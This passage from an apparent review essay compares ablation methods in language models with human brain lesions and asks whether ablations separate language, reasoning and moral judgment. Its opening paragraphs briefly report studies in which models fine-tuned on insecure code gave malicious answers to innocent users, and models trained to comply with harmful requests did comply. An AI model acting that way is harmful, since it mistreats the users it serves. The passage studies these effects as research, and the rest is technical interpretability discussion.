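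The spread is only weak evidence that moral functions can't change separately. Betley and colleagues' comparison suggests that how a model treats innocent users can change largely independently of whether it helps people who want to do harm. Models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, even though they gave malicious answers to innocent questions. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did so without becoming broadly malicious.

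This comes close to showing that the two dispositions are separately modifiable by Sternberg's definition. It has the form of a double dissociation, with training in place of lesions. The separation is probably not perfect, and the two dispositions are not moral domains such as honesty and fairness. But a model in which one variable governed all moral conduct should not have produced this pattern, which comes from the same experiments that made a single factor seem plausible.

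## How close is ablation to a brain lesion?

The evidence that a model can mistreat innocent users and still refuse harmful requests comes from training. To compare models with patients, researchers have to disable part of a trained model and see what it can still do. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) treats lesion studies in neuroscience and ablation studies in neural networks as the same method. But researchers use "ablation" for several different operations, some of which don't remove anything from the model.

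### Replacing a component's output

Most ablations change activations. Let a(x) be the output of a component, such as an attention head, on input x. The researcher runs the model up to that component, replaces a(x) with another value and lets the run continue.

| Ablation | Replacement for a(x) | What stays in place |
|---|---|---|
| **Zero** | 0 | Nothing from the component |
| **Mean** | The average of a over a reference set of inputs | Whatever is the same for all those inputs |
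| **Resample** | a(x′), the output for another input x′ | Whatever x and x′ have in common |

Suppose a component outputs 11 when the subject of a sentence is singular and 9 when it is plural, and the two are equally common. Zero ablation replaces the output with 0, which later layers have never received from this component. Mean ablation replaces it with 10, which removes the information about whether the subject is singular but preserves the baseline, which later layers may need for something else. Resample ablation replaces it with 9 or 11 at random. Later layers normally receive both values, but the replacement is wrong for the sentence half the time, so researchers average over many replacements.

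*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) favours mean and resample ablation because they keep activations closer to normal and let researchers isolate a narrow task. But this makes them less like lesions, since dead tissue does not keep sending an average signal.

Zero ablation looks more like tissue death, but the resemblance is partly superficial. A dead neuron sends no signals, and living neurons are often silent too, so silence is an ordinary input for the cells downstream. But *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component of a language model. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) instead replaces the component's output with the constant that least damages the model's predictions, so any remaining harm comes from the component no longer responding to the input, not from a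 badly chosen constant.

### Removing a direction

To remove a direction, the researcher subtracts from the activations h their component along a vector v of length 1:

h′ = h − (h · v)v.

For example, three units might have activations (4, 2, 1), with the direction v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) representing how French a text is and w = (0.8, −0.6, 0) representing how formal it is. The component along v is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 4, so ablating v subtracts 4v, or (2.4, 3.2, 0), and leaves (1.6, −1.2, 1).

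| | Activations | French (v) | Formal (w) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Intact** | (4, 2, 1) | 4 | 2 |
| **Direction v removed** | (1.6, −1.2, 1) | 0 | 2 |
| **First unit set to 0** | (0, 2, 1) | 1.6 | −1.2 |

Removing v erases the information about French and leaves the information about formality intact, although it changes both units that carry them. Setting the first unit to 0 changes only that unit, but it distorts both kinds of information and erases neither. Removing a direction therefore targets particular information rather than a particular place, and in a real model the direction may be spread over thousands of units. A brain lesion damages a particular place, and its effects are limited to one kind of information only if the brain keeps that information there.

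The example works neatly because v and w are at right angles. Millière and Buckner explain that a network can represent more features than it has units, though the features then interfere with each other somewhat. The features' directions in such a network cannot all be at right angles, so removing one will change the readings along others.

One direction may also fail to capture everything the activations carry about a concept. Iterative nullspace projection, which Millière and Buckner describe, therefore removes directions one at a time. The researcher trains a linear classifier to detect the concept, projects out the direction it relies on, trains another classifier on what is left, and repeats until little detectable information remains. Each step makes the removal more thorough but may also remove unrelated information. The method also misses information that a linear classifier cannot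 detect.

### Zeroing weights

Researchers can also damage the weights themselves. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, did this to one weight matrix at a time. They multiplied each weight in the matrix W by a 0 or a 1 drawn at random:

W̃ = W ⊙ M, where each entry of M is 0 with probability s and 1 otherwise.

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, and s is the severity. At a severity of 0.25, about a quarter of the connections are removed. Roll and colleagues chose not to strengthen the surviving weights to make up for the loss. Removing connections this way is probably the closest of these operations to destroying tissue, because it affects one place, applies to every later input and supplies no substitute signal.

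Zeroing weights need not be local, however. In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) zeroed about 1% of the weights in several models. They chose weights that seemed important across English, Chinese and French, taking the same proportion from every layer. In one model with 7 billion weights, perplexity rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, and 3.8 million is far more than the number of tokens the model has, so its predictions were much worse than random guesses. Cui and colleagues call this a "computational lesion", but it would be very unusual for a stroke to remove a small share of the most important connections from across the whole brain.

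### Five points of comparison

| | Local? | Removes or substitutes? | Permanent? | Does the system learn afterwards? | What else does it disturb? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Brain lesion** | Usually | Removes tissue | Yes | Yes | Passing fibres, distant regions |
| **Zero ablation** | If the chosen units are together | Substitutes 0 | No | Only if retrained | Other functions of the same units |
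| **Mean ablation** | If the chosen units are together | Substitutes an average | No | Only if retrained | Other functions that need the output to vary |
| **Resample ablation** | If the chosen units are together | Substitutes another input's output | No | Only if retrained | Later layers, through false information |
| **Removing a direction** | No | Removes one pattern | Only if built into the weights | Only if retrained | Content with overlapping directions |
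| **Zeroing weights** | Depends on the weights | Removes connections | Until someone restores them | Only if retrained | Other functions of the same weights |

Ablation isn't permanent, which makes it less like an injury but more useful as an experiment. A researcher can compare the same network with and without a part, restore it exactly and go on to the next part. The researcher doesn't have to assume that two brains were organised the same way, and can report every ablation, not just the striking ones.

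### Activations unlike any seen in training

After an ablation, later layers may receive combinations of activations that never occur in normal use. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common interventions often have this effect. Some of these shifts are harmless because they don't affect the network's behaviour, but others are "pernicious" because they activate hidden pathways.

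An example with two units shows how a hidden pathway can mislead researchers. Suppose the first unit is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, but no later layer reads it, while the second unit is always 0 and later layers do read it. A researcher removes the direction that points equally along both units. For a true statement, the activations change from (1, 0) to (0.5, −0.5), and for a false one they change from (−1, 0) to (−0.5, 0.5). The second unit now varies with truth, so the output may change. The researcher might well conclude that the model relied on this direction to tell true statements from false ones, although the intact model did not use the difference between them.

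According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), Makelov and colleagues constructed a case of this kind, and researchers have since debated how often such cases arise in practice. The question is hard to settle because, in a real network, nobody knows in advance which interventions succeed for the right reason.

After a brain lesion, undamaged regions also receive unusual inputs, which is one reason Farah doubted that they keep working as before. But a patient's brain can adapt to these inputs over time, whereas an ablated model processes them with weights that were never trained to handle them.

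The replacement value can change how unusual the activations are. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) adds that results depend on the reference inputs and the measure of performance, which researchers often leave implicit. For example, a model may still give the right answer after an ablation, but with much less confidence. The replacement value does not always matter, though. Roll and colleagues got similar results when they replaced weights with their average instead of zero.

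### Self-repair

An ablation can have a small effect because the part did little, or because other parts compensated for its loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found such compensation in a language model with 7 billion weights. They gave it 1,209 prompts asking it to complete a fact, such as which sport a person plays, and resample-ablated one layer at a time. When they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. Late feed-forward layers, which normally reduce the score of the most likely token, also reduced it less. Together, these effects restored about 70% of the lost score at the middle layers, where they were strongest.

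McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without dropout, in which developers switch off random units during training. Its ability to cope with missing parts therefore did not come from that kind of practice.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for individual attention heads in several models. They compared two changes in the logit of the correct next token, which is the score the model gives it before converting scores into probabilities. One is the change in the head's own direct contribution, and the other is the change in the final logit:

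self-repair = change in logit − change in direct contribution.

If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many of the later layers, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes self-repair more than made up for the loss, so the model predicted a token better without the head.

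Some self-repair happens without another component taking over. Before making its prediction, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and what remains becomes larger. Rushing and Nanda think this may account for about 30% of self-repair. In their example, zero-ablating a head in the last layer of a small model, where nothing else could compensate, could raise the correct token's logit even when the head had been supporting that token.

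Even when later components do compensate for an ablation, they may only be doing what they do in the intact network. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later component always subtracts 0.7 times whatever the head adds, so the head's net contribution is 0.3. If a researcher ablates the head, the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. This counts as 0.7 of self-repair, although no backup has switched on. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues, from tests on five language models, that compensation is a constant property of the network, as in this example. On this view, zero, mean and resample ablation are different doses of the same intervention, and the network compensates in proportion to the dose.

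This affects how we should interpret a spared ability. In the example with the subtraction, the ablation's small effect accurately measures how much the head matters overall. If a backup increases its contribution instead, the effect is small even though the head normally contributes a lot. Both seem to happen. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that ablating ten heads in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, led to 0.97 logits of repair, of which 0.51 came from remaining components contributing more.

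*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for such backups by removing the main set of components for a task and identifying others that become important only when that set is missing. This resembles studying combined brain lesions but is much easier, because the researcher can choose the combinations.

Self-repair changes no weights and stops as soon as the ablation does, whereas an injured brain reorganises slowly. It is probably most like a person picking up a cup with one hand after losing the use of the other.

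### Redundancy in larger models

Roll and colleagues scored text from their ablated models for symptoms of aphasia, using a test adapted from a clinical one. In models with about 1 billion weights, damage to a single matrix in one layer often caused symptoms, and more than half of the responses had at least one. In a model with 7 billion weights, ablating a single layer caused no detectable symptoms, and ablating pairs of components caused very few.

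Ablating several layers at once brought the symptoms back. Removing a quarter of the weights from one type of feed-forward matrix caused 41% of responses to get stuck in repetition, compared with only 2% when the same fraction was removed from one type of attention matrix.

The single ablated layer may still have contributed, because other layers may do the same job. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, had already found signs of redundancy in a tiny network that recognised handwritten digits. Removing two units together did more harm than the two separate removals combined.

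The 7-billion-weight result comes from a small follow-up, but it suggests a serious problem for the comparison with patients. A single stroke can take away most of a person's speech. If a large language model spreads its abilities over many layers, researchers may have to ablate several layers to see any deficit, and the ablation would no longer be local. But Cui and colleagues wrecked a model of the same size by removing 1% of its weights, so large models aren't simply harder to damage. Damage to a few critical weights in every layer can apparently do far more harm than heavy damage to one layer.

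### Retraining after ablation

A patient keeps learning after a stroke, but an ablated model doesn't learn unless someone retrains it. This difference can greatly affect how much function returns. In *Competitive Retraining Reveals the Resilience and Reallocation of Functional Specialization*, Miao and Dobs (2025) studied an image network that recognised both faces and objects. In its last convolutional layer, which detects visual patterns, they ablated the 20% of units that mattered most for faces. Accuracy on faces fell from 92.54% to 30.45%. After retraining, it returned to its original level or higher, even when the units stayed ablated throughout.

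The network therefore depended on those units when it lost them, but it could learn to do the task without them. A researcher who saw only the retrained network could not tell how badly the ablation had affected it.

Miao and Dobs did not identify which units took over. They suggest the object units did not, because ablating those units after retraining harmed object recognition about as much as before. A more direct test would be whether ablating the object units now harmed face recognition.

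Other networks also recover quickly. Meyes and colleagues ablated up to 80% of the pattern detectors in one layer of a larger image network, and most of the lost accuracy returned within a single episode of retraining. But this kind of retraining is more favorable than human rehabilitation. Miao and Dobs retrained their network with the same method and the same kinds of images as in its original training, whereas a stroke patient cannot go through childhood learning again.

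In *Bridging Brains and Models*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tried something closer to therapy on a mixture-of-experts language model, which sends each token to 8 of the 64 specialised subnetworks, or experts, in each layer. They damaged the experts that mattered most for grammar or meaning, froze them, and retrained the intact ones on everyday dialogues and on exercises in grammar and meaning. The model partly recovered, but some of the improvement may come from practice with the kinds of question on the test. The most informative comparison would therefore be with an undamaged model given the same exercises.

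They damaged the experts by overwriting their weights with random numbers. They argue that setting the weights to zero would be unrealistic because injured brain regions often remain active even when they no longer work properly. That is a good argument for damaged tissue that survives, but not for the core of a stroke, where the tissue is dead. An expert with random weights also sends meaningless signals to the rest of the network, which could do more harm than sending no signals.

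Ablation followed by retraining resembles a patient's whole history better than ablation alone. But it combines removal with learning, so its results depend on the training data and objective as well as on the part removed. Researchers who want to find out how a network was organised before the damage should test it after ablation but before retraining.

### Partial damage in a simulated moth

Many brain injuries weaken neurons without killing them. In traumatic brain injury, for example, swellings often form along axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's signals, and block some of those signals. *Built to Last* (Delahunt, Maia and Kutz, 2018) compared this damage with complete ablation in a computer model of a moth's sense of smell.

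They calculated that when the next stage pools signals from a large population of neurons, ablating a given share of those neurons should do as much harm as swellings in about 1.75 times that share. This held for the receptor neurons in the antennae. A moth has about 30,000 of them, and hundreds respond to the same odour, so losing a few makes little difference to the average.

The rule did not hold further along the pathway, where far fewer projection neurons carry more specialised information. Ablation there was about 50% less harmful than it predicted. Delahunt and colleagues suggest that slightly distorting many specialised signals can do more harm than completely losing a few.

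There is no fixed conversion between ablating one neuron and weakening several. Suppose a cell fires if it receives a strong signal from either of two neurons. Ablating one does no harm, because the other can still make the cell fire, but weakening both may stop it from firing. If the cell instead needs a moderate signal from both, ablating one stops it from firing, while slightly weakening both may not.

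Delahunt and colleagues conclude that ablation is a poor model of injury in systems with few specialised units. Their evidence comes from a simulation with one readout neuron and one type of partial damage, and it has little bearing on strokes that kill tissue outright. For injuries that weaken many connections, however, reducing all the weights in a region may be a better model than setting some of them to zero.

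### Nearest analogue or stress test?

Geiger and colleagues make the analogy precise with a model of three variables: the input, the output and a switch that records whether the ablation is on. The output is normal when the switch is off and shows a specified deficit, only on certain inputs, when it is on. The ablation succeeds if the real network behaves this way. The model formally describes a dissociation, and it applies equally well to a patient.

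It is also a modest claim. The three-variable model has no variable for the concept that the researcher hoped to remove. Geiger and colleagues note that ablation studies are meant to establish whether a network uses a concept, but they do not describe how. The model also leaves out the rest of the network, so a deficit that arises through a hidden pathway would fit it just as well as one that arises through the normal mechanism.

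Roll and colleagues therefore describe their results as a controlled stress test, which does not reveal a component's normal function in isolation. Brain lesions have the same limitation, so this is not a reason to reject the analogy. Lesions show what a damaged system can and can't do, and researchers have to infer what the missing part used to contribute. That inference could be wrong in either field. In Medler and colleagues' logic network, for example, the errors after an ablation gave a misleading picture of the missing unit.

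Ablation is therefore the closest analogue of a lesion available for language models. It most closely matches a stroke when researchers zero the weights or units in one part of a model, leave them at zero and test the model before any retraining. The results are best compared with those of patients tested soon after their injury. A patient tested years later is more like a model ablated and then retrained on new experience, without repeating its original training. Removing a direction is less like a lesion, but it tests more directly whether a model can lose one kind of content and keep another.

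## Do ablations separate functions in language models, including moral judgment?

Researchers have disabled parts of language models and tested the models on grammar, arithmetic, physical reasoning and judgments about people. The ablations separate grammar from reasoning fairly well, at least in large models. Moral judgment is harder to isolate, because a model may use the same parts for other kinds of evaluation, and because "morality" may cover several functions.

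### Four kinds of task in six models

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied six models with 24 billion to 123 billion weights. They sorted 46 tasks into four domains according to the human brain network that each task would probably engage. Eight tasks tested language, 20 formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), nine physical reasoning and nine social reasoning.

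Each task consisted of pairs of prompts that differ in one detail, which changes the right answer. "The keys on the table", for instance, calls for "are", and "The key on the table" calls for "is". To find the neurons that matter for a task, Han and colleagues ran both prompts and gave each neuron in the feed-forward blocks a score:

score = (activation on original prompt − activation on altered prompt) × gradient.

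The gradient measures how much the model's preference for the right answer would change if the neuron's activation increased slightly. A neuron whose activation changes when "keys" is switched to "key", but which has no influence on the verb, gets a score near zero. For each task they kept the top 0.1% of neurons, or 1,311 to 2,523 depending on the model.

They then ablated the neurons selected for one task while the model performed a different task. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains.

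| Domain of the ablated neurons | Drop on other tasks in that domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| **Formal reasoning** | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| **Language** | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| **Physical reasoning** | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| **Social reasoning** | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The average of 25.9 points depends heavily on formal reasoning, because its 20 tasks account for 380 of the 580 same-domain combinations. If each domain counted equally, the average would be about 19 points.

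Social reasoning is the only domain without a statistically significant difference. The p-value for the comparison in the table is 0.074. In the reverse comparison, social tasks lost 7.9 points without social neurons and 3.7 points without the neurons of other domains (p = 0.146). The neurons selected for different social tasks overlap significantly more with one another than with those selected for other tasks (8.6% against 3.0%), so some specialisation is likely, but the main ablations do not establish it.

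Two of the nine tasks in the social domain are about norms. In one, the model judges whether acts such as opening a sibling's package are appropriate, and in the other, whether acts such as letting a colleague take the blame are moral. The other seven tasks are about emotions, beliefs, goals and relationships, so even a strong result for the whole domain would not have shown that moral judgment is separate from reading emotions. The prompt format may also have made the social and physical domains harder to separate, because both norm tasks and seven of the nine physical tasks gave the model two worked examples and then a new case.

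### How much the method of ablation matters

Han and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with the one it has on the altered prompt, where a different answer is right. This pushed the model towards a wrong answer rather than just silencing the neurons. In one Qwen model they also tried averages and zeros, which are closer to damage. The same-domain drop for formal reasoning shrank from 32.9 points to 8.0 with averages and 6.2 with zeros. For social reasoning it shrank from 5.6 points to 1.9 and 1.5. The pattern held, and even the social difference was significant in this model with averages and zeros, but a drop of under two points is a very mild deficit by neurological standards.

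Their main method also guarantees part of the result for language. The problems "132 − 129" and "130 − 129" have the same form. A neuron that tracks only grammar will have about the same activation on both, so swapping one activation for the other changes almost nothing, even if the model needs that neuron to read the question. Setting neurons to zero avoids this flaw. When Han and colleagues did that to language neurons, scores fell by 8.5 points on language tasks and by only 0.7 elsewhere. This effect is smaller than those in the table and comes from one model, but it is better evidence that language and reasoning can be separated.

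Selectivity also depends on the size of the ablation. In the same Qwen model, ablating the top 5% of neurons instead of the top 0.1% raised the drop in the same domain to 43.0 points and the drop in other domains to 16.6 points.

Tasks in one domain also share vocabulary, so the neurons might respond to topics instead of performing a kind of reasoning. Han and colleagues checked this in GPT-2, a small model that fails nearly all the reasoning tasks, and found that only language separated from the rest. They also grouped the 46 tasks by how similar the prompts were in meaning. The best of these groupings scored 0.39 for agreement with the four domains, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while a grouping by shared neurons scored 0.78. Topic therefore seems to explain only part of the pattern.

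### Less tidy results in smaller models

Earlier work on smaller models found clear specialisation only for language. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) borrowed a method neuroscientists use to find language areas with a brain scanner. They selected the 1% of units that responded most strongly to sentences compared with lists of non-words, then set those units to zero. All ten models lost much of their language ability. When asked to continue "The quick brown fox", one ablated model mostly repeated the word "fool". Ablating the same number of random units did little harm.

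AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for reasoning units by comparing hard and easy arithmetic, and for social units by comparing stories about false beliefs with stories about misleading photographs. Ablating these units produced the expected selective deficit in only three of ten models for reasoning and four for social understanding. They tested each ability with one benchmark, and no model had more than 13 billion weights, so specialisation might be clearer with other tests or in larger models.

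Their language ablation did not leave other abilities intact either. A model without its language units can't understand the question, so it fails any task given in words. Some people with severe aphasia can still do arithmetic when a tester shows them the numbers without a sentence. A text-only model can't be tested without text, so language is an awkward function to compare between models and people. Han and colleagues avoided the problem partly by ablating a share of units one-tenth as large.

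Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, raise a more basic objection to the language units. Language models contain a few units with activations up to 20 times as large as their neighbours'. A search for large differences in activation will tend to pick these units, and setting them to zero will severely impair the model whatever their function. Ablating random units is a poor control for this because a random sample will usually miss most of the high-activation units.

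Hanna and colleagues instead looked for circuits. They defined a circuit as the smallest set of connections that preserves at least 85% of a model's performance on a task when every other connection carries activations from an altered prompt. This tests what is sufficient for a task, whereas most ablations test what is necessary. They found circuits for ten tasks in five models. Five tasks concerned the form of language, such as making a verb agree with its subject. The other five used language for something else, such as tracking which box holds an apple.

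The circuits for the first five tasks shared few connections, whereas they should share many if models had one network for linguistic form. The median overlap between two of these circuits was 0.15, where 1 would mean that they were identical. The median overlap between a circuit for form and one for another kind of task was 0.11. Yet the circuits for form performed one another's tasks better than they performed the other kind. Similar tasks apparently use similar mechanisms built from largely different connections.

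Han and colleagues found four times as much overlap within domains as across them among the top 0.1% of neurons, which seems to conflict with this result. Among the top 5%, however, the ratio falls to 1.4, about the same as the ratio of 0.15 to 0.11. Some of Hanna and colleagues' circuits contained 3% of a model's connections. The specialisation may therefore lie mainly in a few of the most important parts, in which case a study that includes less important parts would find less of it. The two studies count different things in models of different sizes, so this is only a plausible way to reconcile them.

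### Do ablated models develop aphasia?

Reproducing human aphasia is a stricter test, because patients' symptoms tend to occur in certain combinations. An ablation might separate grammar from meaning without producing anything like Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia.

*Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that it can produce both. The researchers fine-tuned copies of two models on transcripts of people with one type or the other. They ranked the models' components by how much each contributed to this learning, then disabled the highest-ranked ones in increasing numbers. They scored the results on a text version of the Western Aphasia Battery, a standard clinical test. Damaging these components caused a more systematic and aphasia-like decline than the same amount of random damage.

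Roll and colleagues came to a nearly opposite conclusion. They performed 2,528 different ablations on five small models and compared the 112,426 resulting outputs with 6,000 human texts, 5,000 of them from people with aphasia. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked each text for 21 symptoms.

| Symptom | Human texts | Ablated models |
|---|---|---|
| **Unclear meaning** | 45.2% | 14.4% |
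| **Trouble finding words** | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| **Empty speech** | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| **Going off topic** | 31.6% | 39.4% |
| **Getting stuck in repetition** | 10.9% | 43.4% |

The symptoms also combined differently. In a smaller set of texts that human experts scored, 50 of 306 human texts matched a classical type of aphasia, and none of the 255 model texts did.

Much of the disagreement comes from the scoring. Wang and colleagues' main measure, the Aphasia Quotient, rates severity by combining scores for speech, comprehension, repetition and naming into one number from 0 to 100, with anything below 93.8 counted as aphasia. A model that repeats one phrase forever and a patient who can't name a cup could get the same number. Wang and colleagues also used a classifier to tell the types apart, but it could only label a text Broca-like or Wernicke-like. They used the same classifier to check the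 fine-tuned models, so its labels are not evidence about what the ablations produced. A text scored against a list of 21 symptoms can fit neither type.

Roll and colleagues' models always chose the most likely next word, which encourages repetition, and a language model did most of the scoring. Neither weakness seems likely to explain why ablated models almost never had trouble finding words. Roll and colleagues also found that some ablations resemble certain types of human impairment more than others, which fits Wang and colleagues' results if we consider only which type each ablation resembles most.

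The models may still have specialised parts. Roll and colleagues found that ablations in early layers tended to harm grammar and meaning, while ablations a little past the middle more often caused false starts and errors resembling slips of sound. These functions are partly separable, but they do not fail in the combinations that doctors see in patients. A model could therefore be thoroughly modular but divided into different modules from those in the human brain.

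### Moral judgment and other norms

Researchers can't show that a model has separate parts for moral judgment just by finding parts that its answers to moral questions depend on. For example, the prompt "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" has moral content, calls for a verdict on someone's conduct, and contains the word "morally". A component that affects the answer could be responding to any of these.

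In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) tried to tell these possibilities apart. They wrote pairs of short phrases in which one version is better than the other by one of five standards, including morality.

| Standard | Example |
|---|---|
| **Moral** | Comforting or mocking a crying child |
| **Prudential** (one's own interests) | Inspecting or forgetting the tent before a camping trip |
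| **Etiquette** | Greeting or avoiding the host of a party |
| **Aesthetic** | Trimming or hacking the hedges of a historic mansion |
| **Epistemic** (use of evidence) | Verifying or trusting a surprising statistic |

Liga and colleagues had five annotators rate the pairs without knowing the intended standard, and kept the 227 pairs on which the annotators largely agreed. Of these, 80 were moral and 107 involved another standard. The remaining 40 were descriptive pairs, such as one about a harvest after good or bad weather, and involved no judgment of anyone's conduct.

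Liga and colleagues tested 14 models with 1 billion to 14 billion weights. Each model had to continue a phrase that ended in "is morally" or just "is". To score each version, they added up the probabilities of 14 positive words, such as "acceptable", and subtracted those of 14 negative words, such as "wrong". The difference between the two versions' scores measures the model's preference for the better one.

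They had already used a separate set of 73 moral pairs to find attention heads that affect moral answers. They copied the output of one head at a time from the better version into the worse one and recorded how much the answer shifted. In each model, they selected the ten heads whose effects differed most between moral and descriptive pairs. Heads specific to moral judgment, if any exist, should be among these.

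The ten heads mattered as much for the other standards as for the moral one. Liga and colleagues found that, with the word "morally" in the prompt, these ten accounted for the same share of all the heads' effects for moral pairs as for the others (a ratio of 1.00). Without it, the share was slightly smaller for moral pairs (0.90). Replacing the heads' outputs with their averages weakened the models' preferences by the following median amounts.

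| End of the prompt | Moral pairs | Other standards |
|---|---|---|
| **"is morally"** | 23% | 28% |
| **"is"** | 18% | 21% |

Removing ten random heads weakened the preference by only about 1%. Ablating the selected heads also had an effect on sentences that Liga and colleagues had not written, removing 37% to 39% of the difference between the models' scores for acceptable and unacceptable acts on 400 scenarios from ETHICS, an existing benchmark.

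Liga and colleagues checked whether their search might have missed the truly moral heads by selecting new heads on half of the new moral pairs and testing them on the other half. With "morally" in the prompt, the heads' share was 1.04 times as large for moral pairs as for the other standards. But heads selected in the same way for the other standards favoured those standards by a factor of 1.01, so the moral heads were hardly more specialised than expected from selection alone. The results varied somewhat with the wording of the prompt, but they found no set of heads that strongly favoured moral pairs with any wording.

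The ten heads may not be specific to norms. Liga and colleagues tested them on phrases in which something good or bad simply happens to someone, such as winning or losing a raffle. When the prompt ended in "is", the heads accounted for as large a share of the effect on these phrases as on phrases about conduct. They accounted for a smaller share on phrases about things. The heads seem to help the model judge whether something involving a person is good or bad, which is much broader than morality.

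The comparison with patients has two limits. Removing the heads leaves at least three-quarters of the typical model's preference on moral pairs, so what remains must depend on other parts, which could be more specialised. The heads may also contribute more to expressing a verdict than to reaching it. When the models chose between "Option A" and "Option B", which required no evaluative word, ablating the ten heads did more harm than ablating any of the random sets in only six or seven of the 14 models.

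### A small effect specific to morality

The models represent which standard applies, such as morality or manners, even though they use the same heads to judge both. Liga and colleagues gave the models five worked examples, then had them complete phrases ending in "is a matter of". The models favoured the annotators' standard for 81% to 92% of the phrases, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

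In the eight models with up to 3 billion weights, Liga and colleagues found a direction associated with words such as "morality" and "ethics". They removed it from the activations at the last token of the prompt, or swapped it for the direction of another standard. In seven of the eight models, this weakened moral verdicts more than verdicts by other standards. Verdicts on moral pairs fell by 2% to 11%, and the others fell about half as much or not at all.

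This is a weak dissociation, and only in the looser sense. A double dissociation would also require a direction whose removal weakens verdicts about, for example, etiquette more than moral verdicts. The small effect is consistent with the results for the attention heads. If a model reaches most of its verdict by a process that all standards share, information about which standard applies can only adjust the result.

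Ablating selected neurons can seem to reveal a small moral module if the test cases aren't closely matched. In four Llama models, Liga and colleagues ablated the 25 neurons in each layer that best distinguished moral pairs from the others. This weakened verdicts on moral pairs by 5% to 9% and changed verdicts by other standards by at most 2%. They then tried closely matched pairs of situations, such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt or without fastening your own. The first is mainly immoral and the second mainly imprudent. The ablation weakened both verdicts about equally, so the neurons apparently respond to certain kinds of situation, whoever is at risk.

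Liga and colleagues found a similar problem with sparse autoencoder features. The features that best separated their original moral prompts from neutral ones were mostly responding to the word "morally". They were nearly as active on a harvest prompt containing "is morally" as on a prompt about an act of cruelty, and almost inactive when the word was removed from the cruelty prompt. If ablating a "moral" feature changes a model's moral answers, researchers also need to rule out that the feature was mostly responding to the word.

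### Moral value, grammar and price

A shared route for evaluation could let one kind of value interfere with another, and this seems to happen in some models. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) wrote sentences about 17 actions, from donating a kidney to selling fake cancer medicine, and made four versions of each with different numbers of grammatical errors. A second set mentioned an irrelevant background object, such as a cheap or expensive watch. Models rated the first set for morality and grammar, and the second for morality and economic value.

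People's ratings of morality and grammar were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05, but the correlation was 0.46 in a Qwen model with 7 billion weights. On a scale from −10 to 10, the model rated the grammar of a grammatically flawless sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop at −3.77, and that of one about spending retirement savings on clean water for villages at 9.29. Its ratings of economic value correlated more strongly with the morality of the action than with the price of the object.

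The interference was mostly in one direction, as bad grammar and cheap watches did not lower the models' moral ratings. The large closed models in the study showed no interference between grammar and morality, and some open ones showed very little, so this interference is not inevitable in language models.

Cho and colleagues then identified a direction for morality by comparing activations on sentences about good and bad actions. Intervening on it lowered the correlation between the Qwen model's moral ratings and people's from 0.92 to 0.68. At some layers, however, the same intervention improved the model's ratings of grammar. It also raised the correlation between its economic ratings and actual prices from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. Ratings of unrelated qualities, such as the size of animals, showed no consistent change. In a patient, a lesion that worsened one kind of evaluation and improved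 two others would be a striking dissociation.

But the intervention was not a removal. Cho and colleagues first tried ordinary ablation of the direction, which gave no reliable results when they checked it. They then subtracted the direction twice:

h′ = h − 2(h · v)v.

Cho and colleagues' "double ablation" reverses the sign of an activation's component along the morality direction v, so a component of 3 becomes −3 instead of 0. The information about morality is still there, and no brain lesion makes a region send the opposite of its usual signal.

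The reversal also makes the improvement harder to explain. If a model's economic rating were simply the object's price plus the action's moral value, with the two uncorrelated and equally variable, the rating would have a correlation of 0.71 with price. Reversing the moral part would give price minus moral value, which has the same correlation with price, so something else must produce the improvement. Perhaps moral information reaches the rating by more than one route, and reversing it on one route cancels some of what arrives by another. That could also partly explain why a single subtraction was not enough.

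Cho and colleagues therefore show that moral information affects these models' ratings of grammar and price, and that disturbing it need not damage those ratings. They do not show what a model without that information would do. Their result is reasonably consistent with Liga and colleagues'. If the same parts of a model produce judgments by every standard, a strong moral signal could easily affect a rating that should not depend on it. A model can then hold moral and grammatical value as partly different information and still mix them up in its answers.

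Cho and colleagues suggest that this closeness between kinds of value may also explain why the effects of harmful fine-tuning spread, but they have not tested the idea.

### Are moral domains separate from one another?

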